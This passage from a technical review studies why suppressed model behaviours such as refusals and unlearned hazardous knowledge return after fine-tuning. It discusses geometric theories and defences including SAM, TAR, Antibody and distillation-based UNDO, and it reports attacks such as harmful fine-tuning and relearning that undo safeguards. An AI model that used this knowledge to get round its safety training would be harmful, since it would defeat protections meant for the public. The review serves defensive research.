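where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their own hidden states. Early in fine-tuning, all of these gradients favor the half of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, so they add up instead of canceling. Every old fact shifts in the same direction, and group A's answers lose to answers from the other half. But because they all shift together, the differences between them survive. Even at the lowest point, most of group A's facts still ranked the right answer first among the answers in their own half.

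### The role of normalization

Normalization first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. It rescales each state to a fixed length, so a large common shift makes the part that identifies the fact smaller. If the shift is perpendicular to that part and three times as long, rescaling shrinks the part to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32 percent, of the size it would have without the shift.

Palit and colleagues describe the length $s$ of the common shift by

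$$\dot s=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\gamma_{\text{specific}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the length of the specific part and $d$ the number of hidden units. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how much the shared and specific parts of the new facts' hidden states favor the right answers over the model's current guesses. At first, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ is positive, and it starts the shift. The specific parts still point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ is negative, and the model lowers its loss by drowning them out. The shift grows.

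Once the predictions have moved to the correct half of the vocabulary, the shared direction can't help the model choose within that half, and $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ falls to about zero. The model then has to learn each person's answers separately. Once it has, $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ turns positive. The shift is now harmful because, under normalization, the specific parts shrink as it grows, so training reduces the shift for both old and new facts. Without normalization, the specific parts don't shrink, so nothing reduces the shift, and in the simulations the collapse was permanent.

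The later erosion comes from smaller movements that differ from fact to fact. These accumulate throughout fine-tuning and gradually destroy the differences between facts.

The larger transformer behaved the same way. At each stage of training, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in answer scores over group A's facts about the same attribute, then subtracted that average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. The correction is identical for everyone in the group, so it can't supply any one person's employer, which is strong evidence that the model still had the facts. Changing the learning rate or batch size varied the number of steps to reach the lowest point by a factor of three, but that point still came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

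### Removing one direction from a language model's update

Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text, using 422 facts it already knew. They fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages in one set of runs, and on real products and their manufacturers in another. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

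In the dataset of invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then gradually declined. With four times as many people, recall fell further and took longer to recover. In the dataset of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own, even after the model had learned every new fact. One explanation is that a product's name often hints at its maker, since a car is likely to come from a carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and nothing in training pushes the model to undo the shift. This explanation needs more tests because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

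The researchers then split the fine-tuning update to each weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition and removed the largest one. This largely restored the old facts after both kinds of training, including most of those that the product data had apparently erased. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it undid part of the fine-tuning. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

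An evaluator with both the original and the suppressed model could try this edit without any training data. If the behavior returned, that would suggest that a few broad changes had hidden it. But the removed components come from the difference between the two models, so removing them could put some of the original knowledge back. The edit therefore needs a random control and, where possible, a comparison with a model that never had the behavior.

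The mechanism Palit and colleagues describe suggests why some methods fail so easily, although they studied neither refusals nor unlearning. RMU has one random target for all forget-set text, and safety training teaches similar replies to many different harmful requests. Both could produce large common shifts. Later training can reverse a common shift quickly because every example with a similar key pushes on it at once. Harmless instruction data might affect refusals in a related way. Every example shows the model answering rather than refusing, so together they could push the model toward answering. Nobody has tested whether subtracting a common shift restores refusals lost in this way.

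### Deriving a curvature-driven drift

Safety researchers sometimes try to protect refusals by keeping fine-tuning updates out of the weight directions that refusals depend on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works only at the start, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the training path into those directions.

Let $\theta^*$ be the safety-trained weights, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss there, and $H$ that loss's Hessian. If training takes infinitely small steps, the weights move at

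$$\dot\theta=-g(\theta).$$

Differentiating once more gives the acceleration,

$$\ddot\theta=-H\dot\theta=Hg.$$

After a short time $t$, the weights have therefore moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

Let $P$ project a movement onto the sensitive directions. If the initial gradient $g$ has no component in those directions, then $Pg=0$ and the first term drops out. The remaining drift is quadratic, growing as $t^2$.

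With $F$ as the Fisher information matrix for the refusals, a small drift costs about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ in refusal behavior. Springer and colleagues measure the strength of the coupling between the two losses by a number $\gamma$, with $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert\ge\gamma$. Putting the drift into the cost formula gives

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

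For example, suppose a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$, with a refusal loss of $50y^2$ and a fine-tuning loss of $-x-xy$. At the origin, the fine-tuning gradient is $(-1,0)$, so training at first changes only $x$, which doesn't affect the refusal loss. But as $x$ grows, the fine-tuning loss develops a slope along $y$, so training begins to change $y$ too. After a short time $t$, $x\approx t$ and $y\approx t^2/2$, which makes the refusal loss about $12.5t^4$. Doubling the training time from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.2$ therefore makes the refusal loss about 16 times as large, raising it from 0.00125 to 0.02.

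The result depends on these assumptions:

- The safety-trained model already behaves ideally on the prompts in question. An appendix relaxes this to a condition on how the refusal loss grows nearby.
- A few directions with high curvature account for nearly all of the refusals' sensitivity.
- The initial fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- The coupling $\gamma$ is greater than zero.
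- Both losses are smooth, the steps are infinitely small, and training is brief.

Springer and colleagues call the damage structurally inevitable under these conditions. But the fourth condition assumes that curvature accelerates the weights into the sensitive directions, so the theorem shows the effect of this coupling without establishing how often it occurs. The appendix extends the result to sensitive directions that rotate during training, but only if the coupling outweighs the rotation.

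The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. The formula for lost refusal behavior, measured as a KL divergence, leaves out a remainder of order $t^3$, proportional to the cube of the distance moved. The proof subtracts this remainder from a term of order $t^4$, which is smaller for small enough $t$, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. If the initial gradient had exactly zero effect on the refusals, the cubic term would vanish, because a KL divergence can't be negative. But other terms of order $t^4$ would remain, and they could cancel the one from coupling. A fourth-power onset is possible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

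### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested whether refusal sensitivity lies in a few directions, and whether movement in those directions correlates with harmful behavior. They didn't check whether refusal loss grows as the fourth power of training time, or measure $\gamma$, which would have taken too much computation.

They estimated the Fisher matrices from the gradients of 100 safe answers, compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer, as the theory requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so only the decline within those 100 is evidence of concentration.

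They then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each result:

$$\text{overlap}=(R\,\Delta w)^{\top}F\,(R\,\Delta w),$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in one module's weights and $R$ is the random projection that compresses it. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
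|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 instructions selected for risk | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

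With full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmful answers and the two kinds of bad advice from the harmless datasets. It didn't clearly separate the selected instructions, although training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. LoRA also produced the most harmful model in the table, so using it doesn't guarantee safety. Springer and colleagues conclude from these results that not all fine-tuning did damage. LoRA training on summaries or mathematics left Llama's harmfulness score practically unchanged.

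They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, making the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that the score misses second-order effects. The second explanation is doubtful because the score uses the finished weight change, which already includes any drift that curvature caused. The failure is more likely a problem with the Fisher estimate or with using it so far from the original weights. Because the score requires the finished weight change, developers can't use it to predict the risk before fine-tuning begins, though they could use it to flag a model before anyone tests its answers.

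The premise that alignment is sharp is also hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' measurements. Extra refusal training flattened the refusal loss about a hundredfold in most layers. Under the theory, other things being equal, later training should then have done about a hundredth of the damage, yet 25 steps of harmless training still broke the refusals. This doesn't refute the theory, because their sharpness estimates probably exaggerated the flattening and the theory covers only short movements, but it does suggest that refusals can be fragile without high curvature. If safety behavior moves to less influential weights during fine-tuning, as *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues, the initially sensitive directions may be a poor guide later in training.

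In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and tracked how far its parameters moved along two "danger" directions, found by training the same model on harmful data. Movement along these directions rose steadily, while movement along a safety direction stayed near zero. Early in the run, as movement along the danger directions grew from 0 to 6, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

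That late collapse fits a safety basin with an edge. The movement doesn't look like the quadratic drift, which would start slowly and speed up, but the comparison is indirect because the danger directions aren't the theory's sensitive directions. The dangerous part of the movement may also be less specific than it seems, because Wang and colleagues found the danger directions by supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training they used on Dolly, and the safety direction by preference tuning. Two supervised updates may overlap because both teach the model to answer in a certain style.

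### Reversion toward pretraining

The theory of curvature-driven drift explains how refusals could fail, but not why the model would return to its earlier behavior. One proposal is that pretraining has a lasting influence because it uses far more data than safety training, so an aligned model regresses rapidly during further fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this idea to Ji and colleagues (2025), who call it elasticity. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same mechanism as a reversion driven by compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and a model with limited capacity gains more from fitting a very large dataset than a small one.

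*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that early training sets a persistent direction in weight space and that later harmless training moves the model back along it. The paper uses this to explain why refusals erode and unlearned capabilities return.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) reports the most direct experiment on reversion, using a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. It fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of new data and pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data alone and measured how quickly the new behavior disappeared. At each step, the change in that behavior's loss has a slope term and a curvature term. The slope term is large and positive when pretraining data directly oppose the new behavior, but the curvature term can raise the loss even when they don't. The curvature term became more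 important as the share of new data increased, and the loss became steadily sharper along the direction that training on pretraining data took.

This result supports the view that curvature can undo a behavior even when gradients do not conflict. However, it concerns the curvature of the learned behavior's own loss, whereas the drift Springer and colleagues describe comes from the curvature of the new task's loss. It therefore supports their claim that moving in sharp directions damages a behavior, but does not test the coupling or the fourth-power law. The result also comes from a model with 70 million weights, whose fine-tuned behavior may be less robust than a large model's refusals.

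Greenblatt and colleagues' toy networks offer some support for elasticity, since a skill hidden from the start of training took more data to unlock than one hidden afterwards. But Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning on real products hid a language model's pretrained facts and never brought them back, so further training doesn't always restore what pretraining taught. A proper test of elasticity would vary the amount of safety data while keeping the refusal rate constant, then give every model the same harmless training.

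Alignment can also return quickly after it is lost. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that a model previously fine-tuned on alignment data realigns faster when it is trained on such data again. Guo and colleagues restored lost refusals with 10 safety examples. If both refusals and the behaviors they suppress leave traces that a little training can revive, the quantity of pretraining data can't fully explain why behaviors return.

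## Training for suppression that lasts

If a flat loss or a large weight distance keeps a suppressed behavior from returning, training that produces either should slow relearning. Changing the geometry on purpose is a stronger test than comparing finished models, which usually differ in several ways. Researchers have tried this at every stage of training, from pretraining to a final round after the suppression. Most of the experiments concern unlearned knowledge, and there is less evidence on refusals.

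### Flattening the pretraining loss

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 to improve performance on new data, trains a model to keep its loss low throughout a small neighborhood of its weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta).$$

Each step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This takes two gradients per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the training compute.

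*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests SAM on the pretraining loss. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens of web text and then on code. When the models had learned the code equally well, the loss on web text had risen by about 0.1 in the SAM model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. The researchers also trained a finished model with 1 billion weights on another 50 billion tokens, with or without SAM. SAM reduced the drop in benchmark scores by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics, 35 percent after fine-tuning on instructions, and 40 percent after 4-bit quantization. It didn't help when the new data was about music. Before any fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower than the ordinary one (42.9 against 43.2). In a smaller model, using SAM only for the last tenth of pretraining kept much of the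 benefit and added about 10 percent to the compute.

There is fairly good evidence that flatness caused these gains. Curvature along the actual fine-tuning updates was lower in the SAM models. Raising the pretraining learning rate without SAM also lowered this curvature and reduced forgetting. But the small-step formula usually overestimated the damage, especially in ordinary models trained the longest, so curvature gives only a rough upper limit on the damage.

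These experiments measured how well pretrained abilities survive, but a developer may want to remove some of those abilities. If flatness helps a model retain knowledge through fine-tuning, it could also help the model retain hazardous knowledge through unlearning. A flat pretraining loss may not help preserve refusals at all, since a model learns them after pretraining.

### Introducing post-training data early

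An intervention that needs less compute changes when the model first sees its post-training data. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on a smaller dataset of either music text or instructions with answers, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed some or all of the post-training data into pretraining.

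When they continued post-training until the loss stopped improving, this early exposure made almost no difference to performance on the post-training data. After the later fine-tuning, however, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less. Two models can therefore perform about equally well on release but differ in how much of their post-training they retain after further fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found similar improvements in models with 135 million and 1 billion weights.

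The models with early exposure had seen more of the post-training data in total, which could explain the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every model saw each example exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving examples into pretraining made performance worse immediately after post-training but better after the later fine-tuning. The method needs little or no extra compute, but the developer must have the data before pretraining begins.

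Their explanation comes from a two-layer linear network, where the strength of a feature is a product $ab$, with one factor from each layer. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$ and vice versa, so if both are zero, training can't change either. In this model, ordinary pretraining leaves the features specific to the post-training data at zero, so post-training has to alter features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning overwrites them. Early exposure makes the specific features nonzero, so post-training can strengthen them, and later training on data that doesn't activate them leaves them unchanged. Features in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so this mechanism is plausible but unproven in them.

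Feng and colleagues did not test refusals. The closest evidence comes from Greenblatt and colleagues' toy networks, where a lock present from the start of training was harder to undo than one added later. In the linear model, protection depends on later data not activating the specific features, but training on harmful answers would activate the features a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Early exposure to refusals might therefore help against benign fine-tuning but do little against deliberate attacks.

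### Sharpness-aware unlearning

A developer can also apply SAM while suppressing the behavior. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an opponent that may move the weights a distance $\rho$ to undo the forgetting:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the unlearning objective, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set. To a first approximation, the opponent's best move is straight up the gradient of $\ell_f$, so one update is

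$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big[\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\nabla\ell_r(\theta)\big].$$

Suppose $\ell_f=\tfrac12(x^2+100y^2)$ and the weights are at $(1,\,0.1)$, where the gradient is $(1,\,10)$. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM first perturbs the weights to about $(1.01,\,0.20)$, where the gradient is about $(1.01,\,20)$. At a learning rate of 0.001 and ignoring the retain loss, an ordinary step lowers $y$ from 0.10 to 0.09 and a SAM step lowers it to 0.08, so SAM moves the weights about twice as far in the steep direction. Both steps lower $x$ by about 0.001.

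Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr 7B, combining NPO with SAM or one of four other ways of smoothing the loss. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, which was about 64 percent before unlearning. The relearning data came from the forget set.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
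| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random weight noise | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO with a gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

SAM made the model much more resistant to relearning from 20 examples. With 60 examples, the SAM model regained 29 points and the ordinary NPO model regained 37. Sixty texts could hardly have taught the SAM model that much, so it probably still had most of the knowledge. SAM also helped when the relearning data were news, school mathematics or film reviews. It lowered the MMLU score by 2 points, but NPO had already lowered it by more, judging by the 57 that a model unlearned with RMU scored.

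The results depend on the radius. Fan and colleagues used $\rho=0.01$ and found that 0.001 gave little protection, while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. Real relearning can move the weights further than 0.01. Chen and colleagues measured a harmful fine-tuning run that covered about seven times that distance.

SAM lost much of its advantage in a stronger test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made small language models forget either Korean or multiplication and division, then trained them on the forgotten material again. They tried several learning rates and used the one that restored the most of the forgotten ability. Between 40 and 500 steps of relearning, the models protected by SAM or RepNoise became significantly less resistant.

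SAM has also reduced relearning of a different kind of behavior. Fang, Ren and colleagues (*Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, 2026) used it to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that aren't there. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, ordinary unlearning lowered the share of captions with these errors from 49.4 to 41.8 percent, and relearning on 140 examples brought it back to 48.9. With SAM, the share was 34.4 percent before relearning and 34.6 after. The protection was weaker in mPLUG-Owl 7B, where relearning raised the share from 37.3 to 45.8 percent with SAM and from 43.6 to 59.1 without it. By most measures, the captions were about as good as before. However, the relearning tests were small, and a tendency to mention absent objects may be easier to remove than factual knowledge.

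### Whether flatness made the difference

Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothness, and their maps of the loss look flatter after all five smoothing methods. But the maps show the loss along two random directions, which relearning doesn't follow. As the example with two weights shows, SAM also changes the size and direction of the updates, so a comparison with plain NPO can't separate the effect of a flatter loss from that of stronger forgetting. A cleaner comparison would match the two models for weight distance and forget loss.

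The other smoothing methods give another reason for doubt. For a small radius, SAM's objective is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert,$$

which is the objective of the gradient penalty. If local flatness were all that mattered, the two methods should protect about equally well. After three passes over 20 examples, accuracy was 41 percent with SAM and 57 percent with the gradient penalty. Poor tuning of the penalty could explain some of this gap, but so could differences between the updates.

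Experiments on image classifiers give some direct evidence against the worry that flatter pretraining makes unlearning harder. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) found that SAM improved several unlearning methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, whether they used it in the original training or during unlearning. But their best method, Sharp MinMax, makes the loss sharper on the images to be forgotten. It splits the model's weights into two parts and trains one with SAM on the retain set and the other to maximize sharpness on the forget set. It did especially well on images that the classifier had strongly memorized.

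Their theory suggests why SAM could help without flattening the forget loss. In a simplified network, SAM keeps the model from memorizing irrelevant details of the retained images, but the model still memorizes such details of the forgotten images almost as much as it does under ordinary training. SAM also preserves accuracy with less weight on the retain loss, so the developer can give forgetting more weight. This explanation doesn't directly apply to Fan and colleagues' method, which uses SAM only on the forget loss.

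Tang and Khanna report less overlap between the features of retained and forgotten images, and better results on tests of whether someone can tell that an image was in the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues found that classifiers can do well on such a test and still recover the forgotten images after a little training. Sharp MinMax therefore shows that a network can forget without a flat forget loss, but not whether it can resist relearning without one.

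### Flattening the loss on harmful answers

Companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data can't be sure that all of it is harmless. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, prepare a model for this during safety training. They define sharpness as the largest fall in the harmful-answer loss within a radius $\rho$:

$$S(\theta)=L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{harm}}(\phi).$$

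If the loss on harmful answers is 3.0 and could fall to 2.4 within the radius, $S$ is 0.6. When $S$ is small, the gradients from harmful examples are also small, so these examples barely change the model at first.

Each training step follows the direction

$$\nabla L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_t\nabla S,\qquad \lambda_t=\max\!\left(0,\;\xi-\frac{\nabla S^{\top}\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\right),$$

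where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on refusals and $\xi$ is the step size. If refusal training already reduces $S$ enough, $\lambda_t$ is zero and the method adds nothing. Otherwise it adds just enough of the second gradient to keep $S$ falling.

Antibody's target differs from that of sharpness-aware unlearning. If unlearning uses gradient ascent, then $\ell_f=-L_{\text{harm}}$, and the worst case in Fan and colleagues' objective equals

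$$S(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta).$$

Minimizing this both raises and flattens the loss on harmful answers. Antibody penalizes only $S$ and relies on refusal training to keep that loss high.

Antibody's second stage runs during the customer's fine-tuning and reduces the influence of examples that look harmful. Nguyen and colleagues report that the two stages together reduced harmful behavior while the model still learned the customer's task well. The second stage could account for much of the benefit, so this isn't a clean test of flatness. The second stage also requires the developer to control the fine-tuning, so it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

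Related methods suggest that the first stage alone would not last. With a constant $\lambda_t$, this stage is the same as Booster, and tuned versions of Booster failed against TamperBench's full-strength attack. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also penalizes the fall in harmful loss after a small step, and its protection was largely gone after 20 passes over harmful data. A small gradient slows the start of training, but the method does nothing to slow training once the weights have left the flat region. *Antibody* acknowledges that defenses fixed before fine-tuning may fail against many steps or high learning rates.

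### Simulating the relearning

SAM and Antibody imitate relearning with a single short step. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, imitate it with whole fine-tuning runs. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning, and minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

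where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$. The problem has two levels. In the inner one, the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps. In the outer one, TAR adjusts the starting weights so that the attacker ends up with a poor result. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the end of a fine-tuning run is impractical, so TAR treats the run as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, which is the same shortcut that SAM uses.

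The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over many tokens, worked better and eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated run.

They trained Llama 3 8B in this way for 750 outer steps, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology with 26 kinds of fine-tuning. Average accuracy on WMDP's biology questions afterwards was 35.2 percent with TAR and 64.9 percent with RMU. The undefended model scored 70.5 percent. Averaged across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points.

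Biology accuracy stayed at or below 30 percent in 18 of the 26 tests but reached at least 60 percent in four. Someone trying to recover the knowledge needs only one method that works, so the worst case matters more than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that how well TAR works depends on which kinds of fine-tuning it trains against.

For refusals, the improvement was small. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against the ordinary safety-trained model. TAR also lowered a score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3.

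Later tests weakened the claims about knowledge too. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) repeated three of TAR's original biology tests on a released model, five times each with different random seeds. TAR's published results fell within the range of these runs, but the most successful attack run in each test raised accuracy above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's. Training on biology text from the retain set also largely restored accuracy, which suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, while the published version claims resistance to hundreds.

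Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise. Its original test always presented the fine-tuning data in the same order, so repeating it gave the same result. When they shuffled the data, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the learning rates they tried. They also found that, even before any relearning, an earlier TAR model scored near chance on WMDP in the usual question format but much higher when they put the same questions into its chat format, so the usual format had underestimated the model's remaining knowledge.

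Dahlgren and Muhamed found that the model's general ability nearly collapsed, so some of TAR's remaining resistance may come from damage that makes the model hard to train on anything.

### Adding noise and shrinking the weights

Other methods change the weights more drastically instead of flattening a loss. Siddiqui and colleagues' noise-based method and Chen and colleagues' Forget-Retain Pruning both belong to this group. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, start from a measure of how slowly the forgotten data come back:

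$$\text{delay}=\int_0^\infty\big[E(t)-E^*\big]\,dt,$$

where $E(t)$ is the error on the forget set after relearning for a time $t$, and $E^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. In practice, they add up the error over a limited number of steps.

The measure depends on both how fast a model relearns and its initial excess error, so a damaged model can score well. If the excess error begins at 2 and decays as $e^{-0.1t}$, the delay is 20. If it begins at 8 and decays at the same rate, the delay is 80.

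For a convex loss and gradient descent with a suitable step size, Tran and Woo prove that the delay is at most the condition number of the forget loss times its initial excess. Their unlearning method tries to raise both factors, although raising an upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay:

$$\theta_t=a\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{random}}-\eta\nabla L_{\text{retain}}+c\,\eta\nabla L_{\text{forget}}.$$

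Each step of the method shrinks the weights slightly, mixes in new random ones, lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. Tran and Woo report strong resistance to relearning in image classifiers and generators, with good performance on retained data. Because the method combines several changes, it is unclear whether curvature, distance or a high starting loss was responsible for the resistance.

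### Copying the suppressed model into new weights

Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments separate a model's outputs from its weights more cleanly. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues trained an original model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the reference model on both languages, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights.

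Both students ended up with outputs almost identical to the reference model's. When Lee and colleagues then trained them on Korean, the student that started from the original model learned it much faster than the reference model, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference model. Experiments with arithmetic showed the same pattern. Since the students had the same teacher and objective, the difference almost certainly came from what the original weights contained. An unlearning method that only corrects a model's outputs can therefore leave a capability easy to relearn, even if it corrects those outputs perfectly.

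A developer who has no reference model can use the suppressed model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues trained models to unlearn Korean or arithmetic with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on the forget set. They distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized network of the same design. The students relearned the suppressed skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the reference model.

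The student resembles a reference model because it never learns to predict the unwanted material. It may process Korean text during distillation, but its targets are the teacher's uninformative predictions. Knowledge left in the teacher's weights reaches the student only if it affects the teacher's outputs. A teacher whose outputs still reflect some of that knowledge passes part of it on. After RMU, the arithmetic model still had 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3 percent after MaxEnt, and the student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

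Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried randomizing the suppressed model only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student at

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those used to start a new network. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, every weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and receives a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on retained material, or until it has seen the pretraining data once.

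A higher $\alpha$ gave more resistance to relearning but required more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the reference model with 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed to train one. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas data filtering requires labels for all of it. UNDO kept its advantage after 500 steps of relearning, while the resistance of SAM and RepNoise declined in the same test.

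The results on hazardous knowledge are less decisive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise, to Gemma 2 2B after it had unlearned WMDP's biology or cybersecurity material. The model relearned the material more slowly across seven kinds of relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.9 points lower on average, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs between safety and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015 percent of its pretraining data. They expect a developer with more data and compute to do better, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

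UNDO's success fits the idea that distance protects against relearning, because UNDO moves the weights by a large fraction of their length before repairing the model. But selective pruning also moved a language model very far and the forgotten facts still came back, so distance alone can't be the reason. UNDO adds a repair guided by a teacher that no longer displays the unwanted knowledge. Shrinking the weights worked about as well as adding noise. This agrees with Stone and Jupp's proof that, in a linear network, uniform shrinkage prevents relearning part of the forgotten material from helping to recover the rest. None of this requires the final model to be in a flat region of the loss landscape.

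Lee and colleagues tested removing a language, arithmetic skills and specialist knowledge, but did not test refusals. A teacher that refuses to help with a weapon can still answer harmless questions about chemistry, and its student would learn the chemistry from those answers. The student might never learn to write the harmful answer, but further training could teach it to comply with harmful requests by using the chemistry that the developer had chosen to keep.
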